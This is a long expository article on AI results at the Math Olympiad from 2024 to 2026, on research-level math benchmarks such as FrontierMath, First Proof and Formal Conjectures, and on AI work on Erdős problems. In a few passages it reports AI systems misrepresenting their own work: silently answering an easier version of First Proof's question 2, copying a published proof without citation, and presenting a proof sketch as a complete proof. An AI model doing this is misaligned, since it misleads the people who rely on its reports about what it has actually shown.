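In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems on the Olympiad problems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first translated the problems into formal language. Two people from outside the company then scored the solutions: Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that had chosen the problems. The systems solved four problems and earned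 28 points, a silver-medal score, but AlphaProof took days on problems that contestants had to finish in hours.

AlphaProof's best result was on problem 6, which almost no contestant solved. The task is to prove that a function with one given property must also have another. A person would build up general facts about such functions, but AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly until it had a long case-by-case proof. Epoch AI judged that this approach would fail on most interesting mathematics. AlphaProof solved neither of the year's two combinatorics problems, which depended more on finding an original idea.

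In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a score of 35 points, the threshold for gold. Their large language models read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limits. The models solved the first five problems but not the sixth. Five students got full marks (SpaceDaily, *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest*, 2025).

IMO coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score and said that the graders found most of the proofs easy to follow. OpenAI arranged its own grading by three former IMO medallists, who marked each proof independently and then had to agree on the marks. Google's model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, could explore several lines of argument at once. Google trained it on proofs and gave it good solutions to earlier problems and general hints about the IMO.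 OpenAI said its model was general-purpose, used no tools and had not been built for the contest. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects both companies' statements.

Problem 3 was the hardest problem the models solved. It concerns functions f from the positive whole numbers to themselves for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. The task is to find the smallest c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every such f and every n. Setting a and b both equal to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. A further argument shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). Since f(r) = 1, setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n), and therefore r, divides rⁿ − 1. That is impossible, because r divides rⁿ. So f(n) is a power of 2, and more work gives c = 4. Most of these steps come from substituting the obvious values,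 and the models took much the same route as people do.

AI systems reached full marks a year later, at the IMO in Shanghai. Richard Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored the full 42 points. Huawei announced a perfect score for its system the same week, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. RedNote said that the organizers graded its solutions and that the rules banned human intervention. After the students had sat the exam, companies received the problems and had to meet a deadline. Only seven of the 666 contestants scored 42, according to *Наздогнав людей* (2026) on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

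By then, models with this ability were also commercially available. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports a test that the software company Cline ran itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 at a cost of about $3.23, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41. The median contestant scored 16.

### The dispute over conditions

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had won IMO gold as a student, warned in 2025 against reading too much into such scores. He asked readers to imagine a human team whose leader might allow days for each problem, rewrite the questions in a more convenient form, or provide textbooks and internet access. The students might work together, take hints, or all attempt a problem so that the leader can submit only the best solution. If nobody does well, the leader might quietly withdraw the team. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that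 struggled to win bronze under normal rules might reliably win gold. Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed before the contest, and that his remarks were not aimed at one company.

Some of these changes had already happened. In 2024, Google's systems had extra time and worked from translated problems. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in the Scientific American article *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that models often generate many solutions and submit the one they rate highest. She thought students would also score better if they could do that.

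MathArena, an independent project that tests models on new competition problems, illustrated Tao's point when it gave the 2025 IMO to publicly available models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 31%, which MathArena called "Not Even Bronze", as Gadgil (2025) recalls in *AI for Mathematics*. The project's paper, *MathArena* (2025), covers more than fifty models and still reports scores below 40% for every model it tested on the IMO. Even these scores depended on generous conditions, since for each of four attempts at a problem, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against one another in a knockout tournament, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

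A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, then reported a gold-level result from the same Gemini 2.5 Pro with no extra training, only a procedure that organized its work. On these figures, one model could score 31% or 83% depending on how people ran it. Epoch AI reports that Gemini solved problem 3 in one of its four attempts, so Riehl slightly overstated the case when she wrote that none of the public models MathArena tested produced a completely correct solution.

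Tao asked for controlled conditions both before and after the gold-medal results, although a LessWrong commenter under *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* accused him of retreating from appreciation into denial. A month before the results, in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Transcript for Terence Tao*, he described a future contest in which AI systems would get the same problems, time and judges as the students. He wrongly expected that they would not be good enough in 2025. Myers made a similar demand on the Lean community's forum on 28 June. He wrote that a proper comparison needed the official marking schemes, which are not public, and that developers should already have approached the organizers. Google DeepMind's entry met that condition, but OpenAI's did not.

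Official grading covers only the written proofs. Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the methods, including how much computing the companies had used and whether people had helped. The companies' own statements are therefore the main evidence on whether the systems worked without human help, even for the officially graded result.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they matter mostly for comparing one model with another. Almost any high-school student would still score zero with extra time, teammates and the chance to submit only the best answer. Running many copies of a model in parallel also seems fair, since users can do the same in real work. This is a good reply if the question is what AI can do, but it does not make an AI's 35 points comparable to a student's.

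The timing of OpenAI's announcement caused a separate dispute. OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony, while Google DeepMind waited until Monday. The organizers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July, according to TNN Support's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. One coordinator said that the jury and coordinators generally found OpenAI's conduct "rude and inappropriate". Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the company had consulted an IMO board member, who asked only that it wait until after the ceremony. He said OpenAI had earlier declined the IMO's invitation to a Lean version of the contest because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and that nobody had offered it an alternative. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had waited out of respect for the students and the official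 checks, and had then received permission to publish.

### What a gold medal was supposed to show

Christiano conceded the bet even though the 2025 results did not fit the Grand Challenge as written. The models neither received nor produced Lean code, and their developers had not released them. On the Lean community's forum, Kunvar Thaman remarked that the assumption that a winner would use a formal system had "turned out to be weak". Christiano had already said he would pay up whichever language the proofs were in, according to a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

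He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. In 2024, problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under his rule, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. In 2025, the hardest was problem 6, which neither company's model solved.

In two articles for Epoch AI, one writer came closer to moving the goalposts. Before the 2025 contest, he gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a really creative solution to any problem. He wrote that solving either problem 3 or problem 6 would "at a minimum" be a leap forward in writing proofs. Two models then solved problem 3, and in August he called the results incremental progress, mainly in reliability.

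He had good reason for the change. Problem 3 is normally one of the two hard ones, but Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated this one only 25 on his difficulty scale. He gave 40 to the problem that AlphaProof had laboriously solved in 2024, and 50 to problem 6 of 2025. The author had also warned beforehand that medals were "a fickle metric" and that people would need to examine the individual solutions.

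The more common response after the gold was that contest problems are not research. Buzzard recalled arriving at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help" the research mathematicians there. Riehl wrote that a research problem can take nine years rather than nine hours. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), Marcus argued that the skills the IMO tests are far from the most important ones in original mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) added that Olympiad problems have known answers, unlike open questions.

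Essentially the same objection had been made before the gold. In 2020 a researcher told Quanta Magazine that the goal in Go may be to find the best move, whereas a mathematician must first find the best game. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI wrote that a language model's gold medal would be "helpful for mathematicians, but not clearly more". It was also already known that the problems had answers, since the organizers give graders a guide to the solutions. The 2024 guide contained seven for problem 6 alone. Buzzard and Riehl do not seem to have said earlier that a medal would satisfy them.

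People disagreed more sharply about how soon AI would contribute to research. Brown thought AI was close to contributing substantially to scientific discovery. The South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad* quoted an expert who expected mathematicians to be using AI on unsolved problems within a year. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the gold "immensely impressive" in a comment that Willison (2025) reposted. Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not". He pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He allowed that the obstacles to AI doing research might soon be overcome.

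## Benchmarks made of unsolved or unpublished research problems

The Olympiad medals didn't show how well AI would do at research, which evaluators could test by giving models research problems. Evaluators also had practical reasons to give up older tests. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that AI systems now routinely solve over 99% of MiniF2F, a standard set of school-level problems. Once a test's solutions appear online, it is hard to tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. Many tests also mark only a final number, which a model can guess or reach by bad reasoning.

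A problem with no published answer can't leak in this way, and a proof is much harder to guess than a number. But the evaluator may not have an answer key. IMO graders can work from sample solutions, but with an unsolved problem someone has to judge whether a machine's answer is correct without a known solution to compare it with.

Evaluators have tried several substitutes for an answer key. Epoch AI writes a computer program to test each answer. The First Proof project uses questions whose solutions mathematicians have found but not yet published. UQ, a 2025 benchmark, has AI models screen the answers before people judge them. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures states its problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

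*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states the claim being tested as a conjecture that some AI tools will soon do some research tasks in some fields, at some expense and with some human supervision. This is vague, and a good benchmark makes it precise by replacing each "some" with a figure.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in 2024 with hundreds of new problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped create. Downes.ca's *Epoch AI Unveils FrontierMath* reported that the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. Every answer is a whole number or a symbolic expression, so a computer can check it. Epoch keeps all but 12 of the problems private, according to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026).

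By the end of 2025, AI systems were solving problems that Epoch AI had meant for top human experts. In January 2026, Epoch released a pilot version of a harder test, FrontierMath: Open Problems. The announcement, *FrontierMath*, presented 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. By the end of July, the test had 50 problems.

Mathematicians propose the unsolved problems in FrontierMath, and an editorial board (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) judges how much each one matters. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers of importance. A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. A "solid result" is one that a strong researcher would be pleased with as a typical piece of work. A "major advance" would get attention across a broad area such as number theory, and a "breakthrough"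 would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

Epoch accepts only problems whose solutions a program can check. One pilot problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23, with whole-number coefficients, whose roots have the symmetry group M23. A computer can quickly check a candidate, but no known search method could find a solution. Other problems require a method that works for every whole number. The program can't test every number, so it tries the method on numbers for which nobody has a construction. Success is strong evidence, but not proof, that the method works in general.

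Epoch gives leading models four attempts at each problem. It doesn't publish percentage scores, because it retires a problem once somebody solves it. It estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept, so readers can conclude little from a model's failure on any single problem.

In the pilot, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known answers but showed little promise on the real problems. By August, people and AI systems had settled at least two of them, and Epoch AI recorded in its change log whether it credited humans or AI for each. On 11 August it marked the M23 problem as solved by humans. One of the solvers had said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning, and another had said that people made some of the most important decisions. A day later Epoch provisionally marked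 a different problem as solved by AI. That problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A researcher at Anthropic had credited the solution to three people and Claude, the company's AI model.

Both verdicts depended heavily on what the solvers said about their own work. In September Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI. It had previously counted such results as human, but now suggests counting them as AI results in analyses with only two categories, so the standard moved in AI's favour.

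Epoch had tried to prevent arguments about moving the goalposts by listing, in its pilot announcement, five reasons why a future solution might deserve less credit: people did the conceptual part, an old paper already contained most of the answer, a huge computer search replaced insight, the checking program accepted too much, or AI was unusually good at problems that a program can check. None of these covers a problem that experts had overrated. Yet on 5 March Epoch removed a problem because it had decided that no solution would be publishable in its own right, and the problem's page already described an AI-generated solution. This comes close to moving the goalposts as defined earlier. Epoch had a good reason, since a problem whose solution isn't worth publishing was never a good test of research, but the removal would be easier to defend if Epoch had recognized this before an AI produced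 a solution.

### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, started First Proof by publishing ten questions from their own research. They had already answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less. They posted the answers encrypted and released them about a week later, on 13 February. Most of the questions were lemmas, smaller results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one.

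Since the authors knew the answers, they could recognize a false conclusion at once. They still had to read every proof, because a correct proof may be completely different from their own. They set no formal rules or marking scheme for this first batch and said it was not yet a benchmark.

In the team's own trials, the best public models solved two of the ten problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better with internal systems. OpenAI judged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five of its ten attempts had a high chance of being correct. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's Aletheia had solved six, by the majority view of the experts who assessed them. Five of seven experts accepted the proof for question 8, one of the six, according to InfoQ (2026). On the other four, Aletheia either reported that it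 had no solution or ran out of time.

Together the two systems seem to have solved eight of the ten problems, at least in part. Litt told Scientific American that this was better than he had expected, but the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" (Howlett 2026, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

Google DeepMind said that nobody intervened in Aletheia's work. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that its model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand a proof after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts.

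Not all the answers were as secret as the authors had hoped. Hairer had posted a short sketch of the proof for question 1 on his homepage, and ChatGPT cited it as though it were a full proof. For question 10, a model found a faster method than the one Tamara Kolda had prepared. She then searched the literature and found the model's main idea in an older paper.

### Question 2 from statement to verdict

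Question 2, set by Paul Nelson of Aarhus University, shows how much work it can take to judge one answer. The question concerns groups of invertible matrices over a number system such as the p-adic numbers. A representation Π of the group of (n + 1) × (n + 1) matrices and a representation π of the group of n × n matrices each have their own family of functions. Number theorists combine a function W from the first family and a function V from the second to form a Rankin–Selberg integral, whose value depends on a complex number s.

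Nelson first shifts W by a matrix that depends on π only through its conductor, a measure of π's complexity. He then asks whether every Π has a single W that works for all π, meaning that for each π some V makes the integral finite and non-zero for every s. If W could change with π, as V can, the problem would be much easier and the solution well known.

In the trial runs, some AI attempts chose a different W for each π and so answered the easier question, not always admitting it. The best attempt, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, found a suitable W. Like Nelson's own proof, it then reduced the problem to finding a V for which

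∫ V(g) ψ(−Qgₙₙ) dg ≠ 0.

Here g runs over the invertible n × n matrices for which both g and its inverse have entries that are integers of the number system. The bottom-right entry of g is gₙₙ, Q comes from the conductor, and ψ is a fixed function whose values are complex numbers of length 1.

ChatGPT tried to choose V so that the expression inside the integral would be constant wherever it wasn't zero, which would guarantee that the integral was non-zero. But this plan fails even when n = 1, because the integral is then a Gauss sum, which adds complex numbers that generally point in different directions. The sum may still be non-zero, but proving it requires another argument. Nelson traced the error to a result that ChatGPT had called standard, which gave V a property that no such function can have.

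OpenAI then tried the question with its internal model and at first thought the resulting proof was likely correct. It changed its mind after reading First Proof's commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Aletheia also submitted a proof, and the experts who assessed it agreed that it solved the problem.

### Refereeing AI proofs

For the second batch, the organizers ran the systems themselves so that they would know how much help each one had. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten new questions in late May and early June. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no human input. Thirty specialists refereed the answers, with two or three reading each answer, and they did not know which system had written it. They graded each proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or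 rejected. A gap counted as minor if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it and that the correction would not need checking.

At least one system passed on seven of the ten questions, meaning it earned one of the top two grades. That is a combined total, not the score of any single system, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out. The best system got six or seven right, according to Howlett (2026) in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. That system was ProofCouncil, a harness, meaning software that calls AI models many times and checks their work. Its developers' paper, *ProofCouncil* (2026), reports six correct answers and a cost of about $350 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, used alone, cost about $12 per problem and solved four of the nine problems that the developers compared.

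Before the test, each question's author wrote a statement about how hard and how novel the solution was. These statements were poor guides to what AI would find difficult. Richard Schwartz's question was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had worked on, off and on, for about four years. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof. Larry Guth's question had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it.

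Schwartz had also said on record that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own, but no answer met that standard. Two of the three successful answers didn't cite his paper, although one copied parts of it nearly line by line, down to the labels in the diagrams. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected a person's paper for this, but they passed the answers because correctness counted most. On another question, about a random version of the heat equation, one system found a new argument that impressed the referees.

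The organizers published the results of a third batch on 14 October. This batch penalized wrong answers for the first time, to encourage systems to admit when they had no answer. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten questions for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36, and each question was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the remaining scores. A harness called MerLean solved four. Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three and declined to answer five. Humanize, which used a model that anyone can download, solved none. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers.

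The questions have become longer, with the limit on the human proof rising from five pages to eight and then twelve. First Proof did not move the goalposts, because Abouzaid and colleagues had said in February that they planned to lift the length limit in later rounds. They had also said that they were testing only the last stage of research, after somebody has chosen the question and built the theory around it.

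### UQ

*UQ* (2025) uses 500 questions that nobody involved can answer. They had gone unanswered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and cover history and science fiction as well as mathematics. One AI model writes an answer, and others check whether it is worth having a person review. The hope is that a model can often spot a bad answer to a question it couldn't answer itself.

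The screening instructions require the judging model to work out at least part of a solution itself before comparing it with the answer. It must reject any answer that is partial, lacks detail, contains an error, or merely says the problem is open. In 2025, the best model's answers passed this screening on about 15% of the questions, and human reviewers confirmed that some of those answers were correct.

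UQ's screen therefore reduces how much experts have to read, but they still need to check the answers that pass. A model judging an answer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it, and mistakes in research proofs can be hard to find. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an invalid Aletheia proof for First Proof's question 7. GPT-5.4 had trouble identifying the proof's fatal error and was liable to object to a harmless assumption instead.

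### Formal Conjectures

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, released in May 2025, is a collection of mathematical statements written in Lean, and anyone can contribute to it. A solution counts only if Lean's kernel accepts the proof, so proofs don't need a referee. The collection now has 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open problems and 2,923 are results with known proofs. Most of the rest are checks on the definitions.

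The difficulty shifts from the proof to stating the problem correctly. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but contributors have still had to fix 291 unfaithful statements. The most common fault, at 48%, was that the Lean code misrepresented the problem. Sometimes the original wording was flawed. Erdős problem 978, for example, asked whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values at whole numbers that are free of (k − 2)th powers, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. The wording accidentally included polynomials whose values are all divisible by one such prime power, for which the answer is trivially no. Repeated attempts to write the problem in Lean led to a corrected version with several extra conditions.

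AI systems help find these errors. Google regularly runs its prover, AlphaProof, on the whole collection, and the resulting proofs and disproofs mainly expose faulty statements. A person therefore has to inspect any proof of an open problem before it counts.

Google froze a list of 100 open problems to track progress. Google's first runs, on modest budgets, solved none. Since then, 17 of the 100 have turned out to be solved. Thirteen have formal proofs, one followed from another new result, and three had already been settled in the literature without anyone noticing. A second list mainly tests whether systems can write formal proofs of known results. Claude Opus 5 proved 39% of these when it had to answer in one go and 68% when it could use Lean as it worked. An audit found that at least 14 statements on the second list did not faithfully express the intended results. Four of them could not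 be proved as written, and three were weaker than intended.

*OpenFrontiers* (2026) is a newer collection. If Lean accepts a proof, the site attaches a receipt to the submission but doesn't mark the problem as solved. For a benchmark of 200 problems, its makers also tried to prove the yes-or-no statements with the wrong answers inserted, because a successful proof would have revealed a faulty statement. None of these attempts succeeded.

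### What counts as open

The way a benchmark checks answers limits the mathematics it can include. In comments published by Epoch AI, Romik noted that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis would suit FrontierMath: Open Problems but a proof would not. A program can check a single counterexample but not an argument about infinitely many zeros. He expected the following year's breakthroughs to lean heavily towards counterexamples and rare objects. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November passed independent Lean checks, but it was neither a counterexample nor a rare object, so it did not fit Epoch's benchmark.

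Lean can check a general proof, but only if somebody can state the problem in Lean. Partly for this reason, more than half of Formal Conjectures comes from number theory and combinatorics. First Proof's human referees can read a proof in any field, but Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June that they had no concrete way to measure whether AI can invent useful definitions or interesting conjectures. Bloom, Litt and Romik all warned that Epoch's set also has gaps. Bloom said that AI had so far used existing techniques, often creatively, and that the big question was whether it could develop new ones. He thought only experts who read the solutions could tell.

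A problem can also be open because few people have tried to solve it. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30% of them, and in a smaller trial with a larger budget, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of 100. Each resolved conjecture in the main test cost $6 to $10 on average, depending on the model. That is a very low price for new mathematics, but it also suggests that many of these conjectures were open only because no one had spent a few hours on them. Epoch's rule that at least two teams must have worked on a problem gives better evidence of difficulty, though it can't rule out an easy solution that those teams missed.

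Successful AI systems also use up the supply of problems. Epoch retires solved problems, so the ones that remain tend to be harder, and a later model may solve fewer even if it is more capable. First Proof needs ten new questions for each batch and estimates that a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable ones a year. Its organizers also test the questions beforehand on current models, which solved none of the ten in the second batch. If this filter continues, each batch will start near the limit of what AI can do, and scores could stay steady even as models improve. That makes the rise in October more impressive. Fixed lists such as Google's avoid this, but solutions to their problems gradually appear online, which brings back the risk of leaked answers.

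### Who pays and who sees the problems

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, far above any earlier result. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see many of its problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Critics questioned whether a company's score could be trusted on a test it had funded and partly seen.

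Epoch replied in January 2025 that it should have been more open. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around the time of the o3 announcement, and it said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. It added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen. Outsiders couldn't check the verbal promise, but an independent evaluation on such a set could test the charge directly.

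Epoch says it developed Open Problems independently and is the sole owner. Anyone may buy access to the checking programs, and buyers must tell Epoch and the problem's author if a program accepts a solution. OpenAI is the only buyer so far. It can't see the answers in advance, because nobody has them, but it can test as many candidate solutions as it likes. Other developers have to send theirs to Epoch.

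First Proof took no outside funding for its first batch of problems, but it has since accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests. None of that money goes to its editors or directors, and the organizers publish the AI answers, the referees' reports and the systems' logs. Google DeepMind has the closest tie to a benchmark, since it runs Formal Conjectures and tests its own provers on it. But the problems are public, and any competitor can check Google's proofs in Lean.

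## The Erdős problems and the retracted claim of October 2025

The open problems that AI users have worked on most publicly come from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. He wrote more than 1,500 papers and scattered thousands of questions through them and his letters. He often offered money for a solution, from $10 or $25 up to thousands of dollars for a problem he thought hard or important. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, started listing these questions for his own use because he found it hard to remember which ones people had solved. He put the list online so that he could reach it from anywhere, and half expected that nobody else would use it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

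The list suits language models. Most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where the models do best. The problems range from near-exercises to some of the central questions of those fields. Erdős often worded his questions loosely, so Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version of each. He hoped that modern methods would settle the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones that would "demonstrate the limits of our knowledge".

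Bloom marks each problem as open or solved, and by "open" he means only that he doesn't know of a solution. By December 2025 the problem pages carried his disclaimer that a problem's status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website" and that he may have missed relevant papers. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems moved from open to solved, some of them through solutions that were already years old.

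### Ten solutions that already existed

In autumn 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used ChatGPT to search the literature on an Erdős problem, and it found a paper with the answer. He contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. Scientific American reports that together they found lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that OpenAI's staff announced this in October in a series of increasingly bold posts. The first, about problem 339, was modest. Sellke then wrote that GPT-5, OpenAI's model at the time, had identified ten problems "listed as open", which was accurate. Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and added that all had been open for decades. The Decoder notes that another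 OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, knew what the model had done but still used the phrase "found solutions", which can mean working them out or looking them up.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying "This is embarrassing." Yann LeCun, Meta's AI chief, mocked OpenAI for believing its own hype. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized.

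Nobody moved the goalposts here. Weil himself set the standard by describing the problems as previously unsolved, and the results did not meet it. Bloom agreed that the papers GPT-5 had found solved the problems, but the credit belonged to the people who wrote them.

Bloom still thought the search was impressive and needed no exaggeration. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke list the ten problems and explain that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on questions already answered. Ordinary searches miss such answers because different fields use different terms, and because an author may not know that Erdős had asked the question. Problem 1089, for example, concerns how many points in a high-dimensional space guarantee a given number of different distances. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai settled it in a passing remark in 1981,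 apparently without realizing they had. In the months after October, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mostly by searching the literature.

### The first new solutions

In December 2025, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto and his friend Liam Price, both in their early twenties, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They noticed that the model made little progress if they told it a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was.

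Early on Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and wrote that, as far as he knew, it was the first unsolved Erdős problem that a language model had solved autonomously. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published the answer in 1977. That user knew because Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, had already found the paper during an unannounced study of the whole list. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

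By 4 January 2026 he and Price had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier one. Sothanaphan (2026) sets out the proof in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*. The problem asks how large a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. As Erdős and his co-authors had worded it, the question had uninteresting answers in which a and b are simply very large. People on the site therefore worked out what he had probably meant and required a and b to stay below n by a fixed proportion. The theorem is that for any constants 0 < c₁ < c₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, there are infinitely many examples with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n and

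c₁ log n < a + b − n < c₂ log n.

The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so a + b − n = k. If C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x, the condition becomes that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). This holds if no prime p divides C(m + k, k) more times than it divides C(2m, m).

Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that the second number, C(2m, m), has one factor of p for every carry when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 13 in base 5 is 23, and adding it to itself produces two carries, so C(26, 13) = 10,400,600 is divisible by 25 but not by 125. The first number, C(m + k, k), equals (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divided by k!. Dividing by k! cancels most of the factors of p, leaving at most as many as there are in the single term from m + 1 to m + k that has the most. So it is enough to find an m that produces many carries in every base p, with no unusually high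 power of p dividing any of the k numbers after it.

Primes above 2k cause no difficulty. If pᴶ divides one of the k numbers after m, then m is at most k below a multiple of pᴶ. The last J digits of m in base p are therefore all more than half of p, and each produces a carry.

For smaller primes the proof uses a counting argument. It sets k to about c log M, with c between c₁ and c₂, and picks m at random between M and 2M. On average, at least about a third of the digits the proof examines are large enough to force a carry. The number of carries therefore grows at least as fast as log M / log log M, while the highest exponent of p that the carries must match usually grows no faster than log log M. When M is large, the exceptions for all the small primes together are too few to fill the interval, so at least one m works for every prime. Larger values of M give infinitely many examples.

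GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a formal proof in Lean. Barreto ran both, and Boris Alexeev later ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, used ChatGPT to help translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics. Other users searched for earlier work. Tao, who took part in the discussion, wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt.

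The search found closely related proofs. Carl Pomerance had used Kummer's theorem and the near-random behaviour of digits to show that, for each fixed k, m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost all m. Published solutions to another Erdős problem showed that the whole product (m + 1)…(m + k) divides C(2m, m) for almost all m when k is a small enough multiple of log m. Since C(m + k, k) divides that product, the older result already implies the new theorem when the constants are small. The AI system's contribution was to prove the theorem for every constant, using a related method. Pomerance then extended his work to get similar results, and people adapted the AI argument to solve problems 729 and 401.

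Problem 728 met the standard Barreto had set at Christmas, and Tao called it a milestone. In November, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) described the problem as minor and said it was solved with known methods. The two judgments are compatible, because Tao was assessing what the tools could now do, while the notes assessed the mathematics.

Other claims from that January lasted less well. Problem 397 asks whether only finitely many products of the numbers C(2m, m) are equal to other such products, when all the values of m are different. There are infinitely many, and the smallest example in the AI-written solution is

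C(6, 3) × C(8, 4) × C(100, 50) = C(4, 2) × C(12, 6) × C(98, 49).

Erdős and Ronald Graham had published the question in 1980. People later found that China had used essentially the same problem in a 2012 test to choose its International Mathematical Olympiad team, and that someone on a web forum had called it too easy.

### Google DeepMind's study of 700 problems

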